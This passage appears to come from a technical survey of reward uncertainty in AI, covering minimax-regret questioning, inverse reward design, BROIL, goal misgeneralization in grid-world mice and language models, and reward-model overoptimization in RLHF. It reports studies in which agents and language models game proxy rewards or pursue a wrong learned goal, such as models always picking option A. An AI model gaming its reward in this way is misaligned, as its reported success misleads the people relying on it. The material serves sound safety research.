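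The agent picks each question in three steps:

1. It finds the minimax regret policy, along with the rival policy that would beat it by the most under some reward still within the bounds.
2. For each entry, it multiplies the width of the range by how often the entry comes up under whichever of the two policies uses it more.
3. It asks about the entry with the largest product.

Learning more about an entry that neither policy uses is unlikely to reduce the regret, even if the entry is very uncertain. For example, if the agent on the shared drive plans to archive and the rival policy is to purge, the agent has little reason to ask about folders that both policies would leave alone.

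Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 reward entries. On average, the agent had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. After fewer than 100, it had reduced its largest possible regret to zero, which proved that its policy was optimal.

At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. A simpler agent that always asked about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% of its original level but reduced its regret more slowly. So an agent can find the best policy without learning most of what its user wants, if it asks about the parts that affect its choice.

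They also tried a task in which two servers share three units of computing resources as demand changes. A server needs a lot of computation to answer a question in this task. The regret-guided agent brought its regret close to zero with about 200 questions, which covered 12% of the 900 reward entries. An agent that used the worst-case rule to choose its policy and questions asked questions about 68% of the entries. On the random problems, the regret-guided agent even got better worst-case returns than agents that optimized for the worst case, because its questions were more informative.

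All of this assumes that the answers are correct. The agent treats each answer as a hard limit, so a single mistake can permanently rule out the intended reward. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, but any system that questions real people would have to handle them.

### Adding questions to inverse reward design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that asks its designer to compare reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for an agent that books flights. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgot to include this preference because the agent never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training. The proxy reward she wrote reveals only which training flight she likes best. The agent therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight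 and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the second shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

In tests with simulated users, the agent asked 20 questions and then acted in 100 environments it had not seen. Even randomly chosen small sets of reward functions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen sets did better still. The agent often recovered the intended reward completely.

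The agent planned for the average reward under its posterior, so these tests measure the value of asking questions, not of cautious planning. It also couldn't learn the weight of a feature absent from training, so its questions wouldn't have helped with lava.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried to fix both problems. The agent collects new environments in batches, asks about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. With ten environments in a batch, one question was enough to identify the intended reward exactly, although the simulated user had to answer it separately for each environment. When every batch introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 answers.

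Liampas also compared ways of being cautious. Subtracting the variance of the reward from its average worked better than taking the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled rewards, as long as the penalty was mild. But until the agent had nearly identified the reward, even the mild version gave up a lot of reward for safety, and harsher versions tended to stay near the starting point. Liampas warns that with a very large penalty, the agent might prefer an action that is certain to do harm to a good action whose value is uncertain. A worst-case planner wouldn't have this flaw, because it would count the harm as a low return.

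### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL, which lets the designer choose how cautious the agent should be. The agent picks the policy that maximizes

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

with both terms calculated over rewards sampled from the posterior. Setting λ = 1 gives the expected-value rule, and at λ = 0 only the bad tail counts. A linear program finds the policy, which took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells.

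In one test, the agent maintained factory machines that aged through four stages. At each stage it could replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. The agent had no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set CVaR to cover the worst 1%. At λ = 1 the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes at the two middle stages. Values in between made the bad tail much better and lowered the average only slightly.

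In the other test, the agent saw a single demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator used only white cells on the way to the exit, which suggested that it disliked red cells but not how strongly. From part of the grid that the demonstration didn't cover, the shortest way out went through red cells. CVaR now covered the worst 5%.

At λ = 0, the agent that used only its own returns took a shortcut through a red cell, while an agent that measured its returns relative to the demonstrator's avoided all red cells. In a made-up example of how this can happen, the long way round crosses six white cells, the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells. Under one hypothesis, the reward is −3 for each white cell and −4 for each red cell. Under the other, it is 0 for each white cell and −5 for each red cell.

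| Route | White 3, red 4 | White 0, red 5 | Lowest return | Lowest relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | −18 | 0 | −18 | **−3** |
| Shortcut | −10 | −5 | **−10** | −5 |

The long way round has the lower worst-case return because white cells might carry a large penalty. But the demonstrator crossed white cells too, so measuring returns against the demonstrator's removes most of that penalty and leaves the risk from red. Ordinary minimax regret would still favour the shortcut, because the shortcut can fall only 5 short of the better route, while the long way round can fall 8 short. In this example, neither maximising the worst-case return nor minimising the maximum regret would avoid red without the demonstrator as the baseline.

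Brown and colleagues consider BROIL's policies more sensible than those of two older methods. One of them, the worst-case method LPAL, also avoided red, but it is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, which made the agent's behaviour so random that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. However, Brown and colleagues didn't specify an intended reward for this test, so we can't tell from the result whether avoiding red was right. They also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

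### The three studies on the four measures

The experiments measured quite different things, so they don't support a ranking of the rules.

| | Inverse reward design | Regret-guided questions | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss under the intended goal | Not reported | Regret under the true reward, near zero by the end | No intended goal set; bad tail of sampled rewards |
| Irreversible harm | Touching lava | Not modelled | Not modelled separately |
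| Useful work | Not reported | Covered by regret | Average return |
| Questions to the user | None | Under 100 for 50 entries | None |

Regan and Boutilier provide the strongest evidence on loss, because they compare the policy with the best one under the true reward. But their agent can ask as many questions as it needs before acting, and it gets truthful answers. Lavaland comes closest to testing an unforeseen danger, but its results don't include how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

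All three worlds are tiny. The maintenance task has four states and the server task has 90. In all of them, the return is a weighted sum of known quantities, which makes planning and inference much easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the intended reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested this kind of mistake by giving simulated users a reward that wasn't a weighted sum while the agent assumed it was. The agent became confident about the reward but still had high regret in new environments. This is worrying for any rule that relies on the posterior, because a confident agent has little reason to be cautious.

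### Larger worlds

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to agents that learn by trial and error in worlds with continuous movement. In one navigation task, a grey area was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. Agents with a high λ went straight through it, while those with a low λ went almost entirely around it.

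The most useful comparison is with Bayesian REX, which used the same posterior but planned for the average reward under it. Both methods learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region that the demonstrations never covered.

| Average per run | Planning for the average | BROIL's successor |
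|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Steps at the arm's target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

Here the more cautious agent also did more of the task. Under the average reward, the rubbish robot earned about as much from staying in the white area as from collecting rubbish, so it gained little by collecting. Some reward hypotheses gave no credit for staying there, so an agent had to collect some rubbish to do well under those too. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the agent trained with the new method landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it took, while none of five other methods averaged a margin above 1.7.

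These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ for the rubbish robot (0.8) and for boxing (0.3), and they used 0.15 for the arm. Designers who don't know the intended reward couldn't pick the best value by looking at the results. The arm and boxing experiments also had only three training runs each, and scores varied widely. Training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero. In the navigation task, λ = 0 gave a worse average and tail than λ = 0.2.

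In simulations by Ruan and colleagues, their method, which optimizes a mix of average return and value at risk, did better than BROIL on average return and on value at risk at 5%, 10% and 15%. The value-at-risk comparison favours their method because BROIL optimizes CVaR instead.

### Worst-case training against correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward and a reference policy whose behaviour the designers know. They apply the worst-case rule across all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy on that behaviour. The reference policy gets the same average reward under all of them, so it serves as the baseline, much as the training behaviour does in Lavaland.

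Let G be the new policy's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy's average is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let D measure how far the situations and actions under the new policy depart from those under the reference policy. If the intended reward is in the set, the new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

With a correlation of 0.8, the two coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6. With a correlation of 0.4, they are 0.4 and 0.92, so the agent gets less credit for a high proxy score and a larger penalty for departing from familiar behaviour.

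The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. For behavior the reference policy never shows, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the reward could be, so this method also has the pot-of-gold problem.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that optimizes the proxy but penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their method had better worst-case returns in five environments. It also had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The second result is more informative because the method is designed to maximize worst-case returns.

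### Same evidence, different rules

The Lavaland results don't show how much of the benefit came from the inference and how much from the cautious rule. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The experiment used 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations that together covered at most 25 cells. Three methods each inferred a posterior, from which two policies were derived. One policy maximized the average return, and the other maximized the average over the worst 10% of returns (CVaR).

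The methods were ValueWalk, which is accurate but slow; QVIRL, which is new and faster; and AVRIL, which is older and also fast. AVRIL was badly overconfident, because its 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Returns in the table are measured under the true reward and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last column uses ValueWalk's posterior for every row.

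| Posterior | Policy maximizes | Return under the true reward | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With the two good posteriors, the choice of rule hardly mattered. CVaR improved the worst 10% by about 2 points or less, which is within the margin of error. With the overconfident posterior, CVaR turned a policy that was worse than random into one that earned over a third of the best possible return, but averaging over a good posterior still did much better than using CVaR with the overconfident one. This suggests that better inference helps more than a more cautious rule, but that caution gives some protection when the inference is poor and nobody has noticed.

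The grids may understate the value of caution because each cell's reward came from a normal distribution, which makes extreme losses very rare. The risk of extreme loss is much greater in a world with lava or on a drive with irreplaceable records.

The results also show a drawback of caution. The best policy under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst 10%, because it crossed cells that the demonstrations revealed little about. An evaluator who judged policies by that score would reject the policy the demonstrator would have liked most.

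Bajgar and colleagues also tested how to choose where to ask for demonstrations in *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft landing. Asking where demonstrations would most reduce the risk of regret worked much better than asking at random, which supports Regan and Boutilier's approach in a larger world. QVIRL can also learn from the raw screen images of the Atari games *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, but those tests didn't compare cautious policies with averaging ones.

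## Training experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal

Most trained agents have no explicit list of reward hypotheses to choose between. Training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour earns a high reward. If several goals would earn about the same reward, the network can end up behaving as though it had any one of them.

Suppose designers train a mouse in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, and reward it only for reaching the cheese. The reward is correct, but a mouse that always goes to the corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in a new maze, that mouse still finds its way skilfully to the corner and stays there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*,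 in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Earlier work had mostly studied agents that do nothing sensible in a new setting.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options for the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. It scored about 67% when the training options were shuffled too. According to a judge model, the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct number but picked the wrong option in about 66% of its answers. Some larger models learned the maths despite the shortcut. A further 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some of the affected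 models but left others favouring A.

Which goal an agent learns is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, which fits both "reach crosses" and "reach red things". They then offered the agents pairs of other objects. Across 108 agents, shape tended to matter more than colour. Goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage that rewarded something else. This persistence, together with the uneven repairs in the maths experiment, suggests that examples that distinguish between the possible goals are more useful early in training than late.

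### Two theorems about rare levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether a different training objective could prevent the problem. They call each complete situation a *level*, which for the mouse is a maze with its walls, cheese and starting point.

Some levels don't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, because every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *telling* if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than an amount C. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are telling.

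Let α be the share of telling levels in training and β their share after deployment. Returns run from 0 to 1. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels but stops within ε of the maximum. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best average return after deployment.

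A small case shows why. Suppose 1% of the training levels are telling, and ignore the small penalty for slow routes.

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner (99%) | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere (1%) | 0 | 1 |
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0 |

If training stops within 0.01 of the maximum, it can produce either mouse. If 90% of levels after deployment distinguish the two goals, the corner mouse averages 0.1. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which mouse training produces depends on factors the theorem omits, such as how noticeable the corner is.

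A mouse that maximized its average return exactly would always go to the cheese, however rare the telling levels were, so the problem is imperfect training rather than averaging itself. Rare levels contribute so little to the average that a mouse can fail on all of them and still score close to the maximum. With one telling level in 100,000, training would have to come within 0.00001 of the maximum to rule out the corner mouse.

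The alternative is *minimax expected regret*, which applies minimax regret to levels. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels that maximizes the agent's expected regret, and training minimizes that regret. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

An agent that can see the whole level could act perfectly in each one, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, however rare. The corner mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese isn't in the corner, so it isn't such a policy. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best on every possible mixture must be within ε of minimax regret.

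If the adversary is imperfect and only finds mixtures whose regret is within η of the largest, the bound weakens to ε + η. If it misses every level that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, η can be close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

Minimax regret also helps less if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse can open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 for one of the two positions, so the objective doesn't reward it for getting its regret below 0.5 in easier mazes where it can see the cheese. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that the adversary then keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, and proposes a refinement of the objective to deal with this.

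### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in random mazes of 13 by 13 cells. The proxy goal was different in each world:

- **Cheese in the corner.** This is the mouse's original problem.
- **Cheese on a dish.** In ordinary levels the cheese sits on a dish, and in telling levels the two are apart. Reaching the dish ends the episode. The agent's input encodes the dish six times and the cheese once, which nudges it towards the dish.
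- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. Telling levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

The ordinary method was *domain randomization*, which trains on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. The other two methods belong to *regret-based environment design*, in which an algorithm keeps changing the training levels to find those with high regret. PLR (prioritized level replay) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest regret in a buffer for training. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, keeping the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiment, edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a telling one.

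Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimates. The first subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The second calculates the best return exactly by solving the maze, which is seldom possible outside toy worlds.

The experiments varied the share of telling levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested each agent on telling levels. Agents trained with domain randomization failed in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of their training levels were telling. In the dish world, 1% was enough. The failing agents still did well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so their failures came from pursuing the wrong goal.

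In the corner world, every combination of regret-based method and estimate held at 1%, and some held at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact estimate did best, holding in all three worlds at every share above zero, even at one telling level in 100,000. Going by the published settings, a run in one of the cheese worlds at that share would draw only about 16 telling levels out of 1.6 million. Domain randomization trains on each of them once, while ACCEL can fill its buffer with edited copies.

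Training longer with domain randomization, instead of switching to a regret-based method, helped only a little. In the dish world, when 0.1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they had to try out levels before choosing them, but this added less time than extending domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps.

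The results in the dish world also depended heavily on how prominent the dish was in the agent's input. When the input encoded the dish only once, all the methods were fairly robust. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

### Where regret-based training failed

Every method except ACCEL with the exact estimate failed when the share of telling levels fell below some threshold. PLR can only replay levels it has drawn, so it has few telling levels to replay when they are very rare. Agents that did well overall still handled particular cheese positions badly. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no telling levels in the original mixture. Preventing the failure therefore depends a good deal on whether designers have a way to generate the right kind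 of situation, even if they don't know which situations those are.

The worst failure was in the keys world, where ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate did not direct training towards levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Chests are scarce in these levels, so an agent that is collecting keys seldom gets close to the best return by luck. Suppose it has never opened more than two of the three chests and averages 1.8. Its estimated regret is 0.2 (2 − 1.8), although its real regret is 1.2 (3 − 1.8). On an ordinary level, it might have opened three chests once and average 2.5, which gives an estimated regret of 0.5. ACCEL would then train on the ordinary level and make more like it, so its greater flexibility seems to have made the mistake worse.

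The same estimate has a more basic flaw. If a mouse never reaches the cheese on a level, its best and average returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The corner world probably avoids this problem because a half-trained mouse often reaches the cheese by chance.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that a new estimate finds them more reliably, especially in larger environments. Another option is to drop regret and train on levels that the agent solves sometimes but hasn't mastered, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does. This may teach skills well, but it looks risky here because a mouse that always ignores the cheese never solves the levels that reveal its wrong goal, so it would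 rarely see them.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied regret-based environment design to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. One model both writes training environments as code and learns to solve them. It estimates regret by comparing its scores with and without a hint, so the estimate doesn't depend on a lucky success. At the largest size, this method beat training on the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests of maths, science, coding and reasoning. These tests measure ability, so they don't show whether the method prevents a model from learning the wrong goal. The model also writes the code that gives the reward, which is a weakness if the intended goal is in doubt.

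### Why worst-case value doesn't work

An adversary could also look for the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. If the example also included a maze in which walls seal off the cheese, every mouse would score 0 there. The corner mouse and the cheese mouse would then have the same worst-case return, so the worst-case rule would rank them equally. This is the same missing baseline problem that arises with an unavoidable cost. The sealed maze adds nothing to either mouse's regret, because no policy could do better there.

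Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that worst-case training can permit an agent to learn the wrong goal when the best possible return on some levels is low. It did worse in their experiments, where the agents didn't learn to handle ordinary levels either. For most training mixtures in the corner world, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn ordinary levels. Agents can't earn a reward on unsolvable levels, so those levels give them nothing to learn from.

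### A correct reward in the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once designers find levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, they can train the agent on them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases. In Lavaland, for example, the designer wrote the reward without thinking of lava.

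Regret-based training could make an agent less safe if the reward is wrong. An agent that took the long way around lava would earn less than the best possible return under the written reward, so the adversary would keep choosing lava levels until the agent learned to walk straight through. On the shared drive, if the designers wrote H1 as the reward, training would teach the agent to purge and would remove its caution about records with no other copy.

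The adversary in these experiments varies the situation but keeps the reward fixed, whereas an agent unsure of its instructions needs protection against different rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng let the adversary vary the reward, but they optimize worst-case return instead of regret. One could try to combine the approaches by treating the intended goal as a hidden part of the level, like the cheese behind the doors. No policy could then bring regret to zero under every hypothesis. On the shared drive, for example, even archiving can fall 5 short of the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as underspecified in levels that distinguish between goals and still encourage safe behaviour there, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

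The mouse also can't damage anything in the three worlds. It can only earn its reward or waste its time, so the experiments can't show whether low regret prevents catastrophes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a catastrophe using two reference points instead of the best possible policy: the value of not deploying the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose these are 0.98 and 0.90, and the best policy is worth 1. An agent with a regret of only 0.05 is worth 0.95, which is worse than not deploying it by more than a third of the distance between the two reference points.

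Sometimes designers can't produce any levels before deployment that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may return a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A regret-maximizing adversary can't help, because it has no level in which the two goals differ. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explored letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This requires the agent to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, which can be hard because a maze with the cheese three squares from the corner looks much like any other maze.

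## Training experiments on language models with unreliable reward models

The grid-world experiments assumed that the reward in every level was correct. A language model often trains on a reward that another network has estimated from people's choices, so the reward itself can be wrong. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
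2. Developers train a *reward model* to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If two answers score r and r′, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r′))).
3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores.

A simpler alternative to the last step is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

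The reward model's learned score is the proxy reward. Standard RLHF comes close to the most-likely rule because developers keep the one reward model that best fits the comparisons and train the language model as if that reward model were right.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained to score very high on a learned reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

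The curves follow simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score is

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the bracket. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

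The likely cause of the fall in the gold score is that the proxy's errors grow on answers unlike those it was trained on. Random noise doesn't explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the increase would be smaller. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

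*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. It notes that the true reward also rises and then falls in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test ensembles against this problem in language models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which amounts to a short list of reward hypotheses. They then combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Here is a made-up example with a penalty weight of 0.5:

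| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | **2** | −2 | 0 |
| Plain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** |

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from one formula, −β log 𝔼[e^(−r/β)]. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The formula takes the expected value of the curved utility −e^(−x/β) and converts it back into a score. With β at 5, this utility ranked archiving first in the shared-drive example.

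Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 1.4 billion and, in their main tests, reward models with 44 million. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimization, but optimizing its minimum score or penalizing variance did not.

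With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization took a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

The variance among the five scores helps explain why the mean did worse. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model was trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when the training penalized variance. Training on the mean apparently pushed the language model towards answers that one or two faulty reward models had overrated.

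Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives. The differences between rules were small, and the mean was usually best or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarization task.

The source of the differences among the five reward models mattered more. Coste and colleagues had varied only the later stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied pretraining, by pretraining five networks from scratch and training five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two with different pretraining often disagreed on unusual answers, and picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. On the summarization task with the largest reward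 models, summaries picked by a single reward model beat those from the starting model 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

Taking the minimum also brings back the baseline problem. Human comparisons provide information only about differences between scores, so a reward model fits the data equally well if any constant is added to all its scores for a prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean, but it can change which has the highest minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constant by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

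*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless favours using the lowest score in the ensemble, on the grounds that this is simpler and better suited to uncertainty from limited data. Its reward models share one network and differ only in a final layer, so they take little compute. The results on pretraining suggest that such an ensemble may share many errors.

Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles. After training against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, an assistant formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and included much longer copied passages, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble had rewarded these patterns.

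Suppose all five reward models in the example gave a padded, empty answer a score of 2.5. Its mean, minimum and penalized scores would all be 2.5, and it would beat both other answers under every rule. A cautious rule cannot protect against an error that all the hypotheses share, just as it cannot account for a goal that nobody listed.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues start from a single learned reward model and consider every reward close to it. For one prompt, the set contains every list of scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores sum to at most δ. They define the set over populations of users, but it reduces to this simpler form because only the mean reward affects the average return.

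Let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of answer i and πᵢ the probability that the language model gives it. An adversary who wants to lower the model's value takes the whole budget from its most frequent answer, so the worst-case value is

Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ.

An adversary who wants to raise the regret adds the whole budget to one answer that already scores well but that the model seldom gives. The worst-case regret is

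δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

Suppose answers A, B and C have learned scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 1.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Regret rule | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.32 | **0.48** |
| Worst-case-value rule | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | **0.40** | 0.60 |

The greedy policy always gives A. If B is underrated by 1, its true value is 1.8, and the greedy policy falls 0.80 short. The regret rule limits this loss by giving B 40% of the time. When B is underrated, the rule earns 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.32 on average, which is 0.48 below 1.8. When A is underrated by 1 instead, the rule earns 1.52 on average, which is 0.48 below 2.0.

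Wang and colleagues call their solution water-filling. They lower a threshold until the amounts by which the scores exceed it add up to δ. Here the threshold is 0.4, and A and B exceed it by 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by δ gives the probabilities. (In other cases some probability is left over, and it goes to the top answer.)

The worst-case-value rule sets how many answers to use and then splits the probability evenly between them, regardless of which scored higher. It would still give B half of the probability whether B scored 0.7 or 0.95, whereas the regret rule would give it 0.35 or 0.475 respectively.

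If the true reward ranks the answers in the same order as the learned one, the regret rule provably earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value rule. When the learned scores in the example are exactly right, the regret rule averages 0.92, the worst-case-value rule 0.90, and the greedy policy 1.0. No hedging rule can beat the greedy policy when the order is correct, so the theorem only compares how much reward the two rules give up and doesn't show that hedging is worthwhile.

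Both rules spread the probability more widely as δ grows. With δ = 2, the regret rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the worst-case-value rule gives each a third. A larger allowance for error therefore makes the model more likely to give the answer with the lowest score, which is odd for a cautious rule. If C contained dangerous instructions, the model would give them more often.

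### A bonus for neglected answers

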